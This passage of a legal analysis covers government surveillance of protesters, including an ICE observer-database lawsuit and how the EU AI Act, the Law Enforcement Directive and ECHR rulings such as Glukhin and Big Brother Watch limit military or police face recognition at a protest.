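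After obtaining internal documents and sworn testimony, the plaintiffs asked for an injunction on 2 October 2026 in Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026). According to the motion, the agent who had telephoned Williams had also entered her in an investigative database, which led to the border stop, and had labelled other observers "professional protestors". When one team reported leading observers to their own homes, the operation's command centre replied "Take em home". The department's official witness testified that agents may do this. *ICE Is Reportedly Putting ICE Observers, Protesters in a Palantir Database* (McKay, 2026), citing Wired, identifies the database as ICM. InternetUA's *ICE могли збирати досьє на протестувальників у базі Palantir* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the American coverage, reports that Homeland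 Security called the suit baseless and again denied keeping a database of domestic terrorists.

The motion is one side's argument, and the court has redacted parts of it, but it quotes the government's own messages and witnesses, so it is fairly certain that the records exist. It is much less certain how common they are, because the plaintiffs could examine only two of the 24 teams. The plaintiffs call the records retaliation for protected speech, while ICE says it collects such information only where it suspects an offence or a danger.

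Both sides could be telling the truth about the database. When a system joins all of an agency's files, an officer can search for a label such as "professional protestor" and get a list at once, so the agency doesn't need to keep a separate list of protesters. The agency can therefore easily deny having a protester database, and lawmakers would learn more by asking which labels the system allows and how many people have them.

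There is no evidence that Palantir's software picked out these observers. An agent saw a car, looked up its owner and typed in a record, and the software only stored that record where other officers could find it. The alert at the border may have come instead from TECS, an older government system that border officers consult when they check a passport, since the plaintiffs also want changes to Williams's file there. A database from a company with no military customers would have raised the same problem, which also arose in the 1960s with the much cruder equipment that Army clerks used at Fort Holabird.

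The border stop may matter a lot in court, because the protesters in *Laird v. Tatum* could point to nothing like it. Williams and Pantos were without their phones and keys for about an hour, and they say a file was the reason. They want the court to order Williams's records archived so the label no longer affects her, and to bar agents from using information gathered because of protected activity. In late November, Protect Democracy's page on the case, *Defending Maine communities from federal surveillance and intimidation* (2026), listed no ruling on the request.

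## European rules on how a system is used

American law can apply different rules to an Air Force crew and a border agency crew flying the same Predator over the same protest. European rules would mostly treat the two crews alike, because those rules depend on the purpose of the flight. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, bans some uses of AI and sets conditions for others. The Law Enforcement Directive governs personal data in police work. The European Convention on Human Rights, which also binds the United Kingdom, protects privacy and free expression against every part of the state, including the army.

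### When a military system comes under the AI Act

Article 2(3) of the Act excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by an army or a private contractor. Under Recital 24, part of the Act's preamble, a military system comes under the Act if it is used "temporarily or permanently" for law enforcement or public security, and whoever uses it that way must make sure it complies. Recitals are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles, and the word "exclusively" in Article 2(3) supports the same reading.

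The Act's definition of law enforcement includes work that others do for the police "on their behalf", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial online edition. Soldiers who fly the drone at the police's request are therefore using it for law enforcement, whether they participate directly or only support the police.

A company that sells one product to both the army and the police must make it comply with the Act, although the Act does not apply when the army uses it for military purposes. The Act also covers systems abroad if their results are intended for use in the Union. If a foreign army analysed the video and sent alerts to French police, the army might be exempt, because the Act excludes foreign public authorities working under a law enforcement agreement with adequate safeguards. The French police would still be responsible for how they used the alerts.

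### Live face recognition

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places for law enforcement, which mainly means software that compares passers-by with a watchlist immediately or after a short delay. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu contains three exceptions. Police may use such systems to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use them to counter a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also use them to find someone suspected or convicted of a crime on a fixed list, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

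The exceptions apply only in countries that pass a law allowing them, and that law can be stricter than the Act. A court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance and limit its duration, area and targets to what is strictly necessary. In an emergency the police can start first, but must apply for approval within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data and the results. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of someone they are specifically looking for, and a match alone cannot justify a decision with adverse legal effects on that person.

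Suppose police want 30 of the 500 people on the protest watchlist for listed crimes and the rest for vandalism, unpaid fines or breaking the conditions of earlier marches. In a country with a suitable law, they could ask a judge to approve a search for the 30 but would have to drop the other 470. At the National Physical Laboratory's error rates, the shorter list would also cut expected false alerts from 1.7 to about 0.1 at a threshold of 45.

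Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains that the ban does not cover later searches of recorded video. Police who film the march and search for a suspect's face the next day will need authorisation in advance or within 48 hours, with some exceptions, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. The Act forbids searches with no link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person. These conditions are much looser than those for live matching, but a protester whom police identify a day later may be just as reluctant to march again.

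### Target lists and high-risk systems

Article 5 also bans software that predicts whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or an assessment of personality traits. It allows software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on verifiable facts.

The ban might cover a list of the 500 residents most likely to be violent, but the word "solely" makes this arguable. European police who copied Operation LASER, the Los Angeles points system, could argue that its scores rested partly on facts about crime, such as arrests with a handgun. Critics could reply that a criminal record is part of a profile, and that the scores did not help officers investigate any particular offence. The ban would not have covered PredPol, because it ranked places rather than people.

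Another ban covers software that infers political opinions or religion from biometric data such as faces, but not a language model that infers them from what people write.

The Act permits other sensitive systems but classes them as "high-risk". *Annex III*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists them, including remote biometric identification and several police uses. Suppliers must assess risks, check the training data, document the design, and test the system's accuracy. Police and other public users must assess the effect on fundamental rights, put competent people in charge of the system, and keep its logs for at least six months.

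For high-risk face recognition, the Act also requires two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If two officers, each wrong a third of the time, independently checked the 68 alerts in the first protest calculation and both had to agree, about eight true alerts and six false ones would remain. Most stops would be correct, but the police would miss ten of the 18 listed people the software had found. The Act lets national or EU law exempt police from the rule if applying it would be disproportionate.

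| Step at the protest | Position under the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the crowd | No specific rule | |
| Following someone by clothing and build | No specific ban if the software does not establish who the person is | |
| Matching faces with the watchlist live | Banned outside the three exceptions | 2 February 2025 |
| Searching stored video for a suspect's face | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
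| Ranking residents by their risk of violence | Banned if based solely on profiling or personality traits, otherwise high-risk | 2 February 2025 for the ban, 2 December 2027 for the high-risk duties |

The high-risk duties in Annex III were due to start in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2027 because technical standards and national oversight arrangements were late. Only one of the standards was ready by October 2026, according to the updated timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The bans in article 5 on live face recognition and on predicting crime did not change.

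### Old systems and military suppliers

If a system is already in service when the high-risk duties begin, they apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

An army that had used its software since 2024 and first lent it to the police in 2028 could claim this extra time. Critics of the police could answer that the software entered service for policing only in 2028, since the Act did not apply to its earlier use. The amended text does not clearly settle this dispute, but it does make clear that the bans in article 5 apply to old systems too.

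Besliu (2026), in *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, notes that a product designed only for the military would not have gone through the Act's conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the rules. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi told her that checking a product when it enters civilian use is too late to establish how the developers collected data and trained the model. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify replied that defence products already have to meet procurement and certification standards. Those standards may show that a product is reliable, but the police would still need to know whether it is accurate on a European crowd.

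Under the Act, an organisation that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one by changing its purpose takes on the supplier's duties. The 2026 amendments require the original supplier to hand over documents, describe known failures and give technical access for testing. But the supplier has no such duty if it has clearly specified that its system is "not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". A defence company could put that statement in its manual. The police would then be legally responsible for a system they could not properly examine, which should be a reason not to use it.

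### Who decides what counts as national security

A government could try to avoid the Act altogether by describing the protest flight as national security, a term the Act does not define. Prabu and Wisniak argue in *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* (2026) that the term's vagueness lets states bypass fundamental rights. A Slovenian campaign group warns in EDRi's *The AI Act isn't enough* (2025) that the Act's exemptions could enable mass surveillance of protests. The Good Lobby, another campaign group, cites an investigation that found France had led the governments asking for broad wording.

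The EU's Court of Justice has limited such claims. In October 2020 it ruled on French, Belgian and British laws that made phone and internet companies keep or hand over records of their customers' communications. The governments argued that EU law did not apply because the EU treaties left national security to them. The Court held that invoking national security does not by itself exempt a state from EU law when it makes companies process data. It ruled out the general transfer of records to British security agencies. In the French and Belgian cases, known as *La Quadrature du Net*, it allowed states to make companies keep everyone's records only during a serious threat to national security that was genuine and present or foreseeable, for a limited period and subject to independent review.

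The Court also defined national security as concerning threats that could seriously destabilise a country's basic structures, such as terrorism. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) quotes the Court's distinction between these threats and the general risk of "tensions or disturbances, even of a serious nature". Most marches, including those likely to involve vandalism, would fall under public security.

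Verfassungsblog goes further and argues that the AI Act's exclusion may conflict with the 2020 judgment, because the exclusion covers private companies, while the Court left only purely governmental activity outside EU law. The argument is plausible but untested. The Court was interpreting a directive that regulates communications companies, and the AI Act's legislators chose a broader exclusion.

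A court's definition also has limited effect if judges accept the government's assessment of the threat. In April 2021 the Conseil d'État applied the 2020 ruling and found that the threats to France justified keeping everyone's connection records, provided the government regularly reviewed the need. The government has since renewed the measure a year at a time.

### The Law Enforcement Directive

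The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 applies to "competent authorities" that process personal data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. These can include bodies other than the police if national law gives them these tasks, so soldiers whom a prefect requisitions to help keep order may well qualify. The Directive covers ordinary software as well as AI, and its rules already apply.

Article 10 allows authorities to process biometric data to identify a person only where this is strictly necessary and suitable safeguards protect the person's rights. They also generally need a specific legal basis. In January 2023, in a case about Bulgarian police, the Court of Justice held that national law could not require police to fingerprint and photograph everyone accused of an intentional crime without a check that this was strictly necessary. Live matching in the square would convert the faces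 of up to 50,000 people into biometric data, although the police suspect almost none of them of anything.

The Directive excludes activities outside EU law, including national security. If military intelligence filmed the march for its own purposes, the Directive might not cover the filming. The Directive would cover the police once they received the video and used it to investigate a crime.

### Glukhin and Big Brother Watch

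The European Convention on Human Rights has no general exclusion for national security. Under article 8, a state may interfere with private life only if the interference is based on sufficiently clear law, serves a listed legitimate aim and is "necessary in a democratic society". National security is one of the listed aims, so a government that invokes it still has to meet the other two conditions.

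The European Court of Human Rights applied this test to a protester in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who faced prison over peaceful protests. Police found pictures of the ride on Telegram, identified Glukhin and arrested him in the metro a week later. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to give notice of a one-man demonstration using an object that he could quickly assemble.

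Glukhin said that police had used face recognition first on the online pictures and then live on the metro's cameras. Because Russian law did not require police to record such uses and the government did not expressly deny his claim, the judges inferred that it was true. They strongly doubted that Russian law was clear enough, but decided the case on whether the police's methods were necessary. They held that live face recognition needs the highest level of justification, which was missing here because Glukhin's offence was minor and he had endangered nobody. They unanimously found violations of his rights to private life and free expression, and warned that such methods could discourage people from protesting.

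*Glukhin* covers identification from recorded images as well as live matching, so police could not avoid the judgment by running the match a day later. Its effect on the protest watchlist depends on why people are on the list. Listing people for minor protest offences would closely resemble *Glukhin*. Police looking for an armed robber who joined the march could argue that they were not identifying anyone for protesting, though they would have to scan thousands of peaceful protesters to find the robber.

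*Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021) concerned the surveillance of whole populations. After Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013, campaigners and journalists challenged Britain's tapping of internet cables. GCHQ collected traffic in bulk, filtered it with search terms called selectors, and had analysts examine some of what remained.

The judges accepted that bulk interception could be valuable against serious threats and did not forbid it. But they required "end-to-end safeguards", because the intrusion into privacy grows as officials move from collecting data to filtering it, examining it and keeping it. An independent body must approve the operation when officials define its purpose and scope, and there must be independent supervision while it runs and independent review afterwards. The British system failed because a minister issued the warrants, applications did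 not list the categories of selectors, and staff did not need prior internal approval for selectors linked to a particular person. The judges found violations of the rights to private life and free expression.

The drone follows a similar sequence to interception. It films everyone and uses a watchlist instead of selectors, an officer examines the alerts, and a server stores the video. The European Court has not applied the interception safeguards to face recognition, and filming a square reveals less than reading private messages. But live matching links a name to attendance at a political event, so there is a good case for requiring independent approval.

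### The protest in France and in Britain

French law is stricter than the AI Act because it bans face recognition on police drone footage and does not include the Act's three exceptions. The French Parliament could repeal this ban but not the Act's, which would still apply until France passed a law using the exceptions. France does not appear to have passed one. Even under such a law, a prefect could not give the required approval, because prefects are not independent of the government.

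The AI Act applies in the same way whether gendarmes fly the drone or soldiers fly it under a requisition. The crowd software that France first allowed for the Olympics does not identify people, so the ban on live face recognition does not apply to it. An air force Reaper that records the march while guarding the airspace remains outside the Act as a defence system. But if the police later search that recording for a face, they are using AI for law enforcement, which the Act covers, and the French condition on drone footage should forbid the search anyway.

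The AI Act does not apply in Britain, where no law limits live matching to serious crimes or requires a judge's approval. The Data Protection Act 2018 keeps the Directive's strict test for biometric data. The Convention also requires the use to be necessary, and under the Human Rights Act British courts must take the Strasbourg judgments into account. After *Bridges*, the police need a policy that limits whom they look for and where. *Glukhin* suggests that even a clear policy would not justify scanning a peaceful march for people wanted over trivial protest offences.

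*Big Brother Watch* also raises a doubt about military help under MACA. A defence minister approves the drone, and the British interception system failed partly because it relied on ministerial approval. If the same standard applied, the police would need an independent body to approve the face matching, even if the minister had considered the request carefully.

### Whether the exemptions reopen the gap

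Article 5 of the AI Act applies to live face matching for the police whether a soldier, a police officer or a hired company runs it, so the ban covers operators that the Posse Comitatus Act does not. The Convention covers the same conduct even where the AI Act does not apply.

Critics reply that a state can avoid the Act's limits by choosing which label to apply. Enforcement has also been slow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found in early 2026, a year after the bans began, that no authority had announced any action over the banned practices and that responsibility for enforcing them was split among many bodies. Police register their high-risk systems in a non-public part of the EU database. Each country decides how far its public authorities can be fined.

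The AI Act exemption is hard to defend when the police have asked for the drone. A written request or requisition for help with a march is evidence of a law enforcement purpose, and a court could read it. The exemption is much stronger when an army or an intelligence agency starts the surveillance on its own initiative. The Act then applies only when the police use the system or put its results through their own AI, so it may not apply when an officer receives only a name and a location.

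The Convention still applies to that tip if the person can show where it came from. *Glukhin* can help them do so, because the judges inferred the use of face recognition from the circumstances, without an official admission. But Glukhin had been arrested, which gave him a case to bring. If the army identified a protester and nobody stopped them, a court would have nothing from which to draw that inference.
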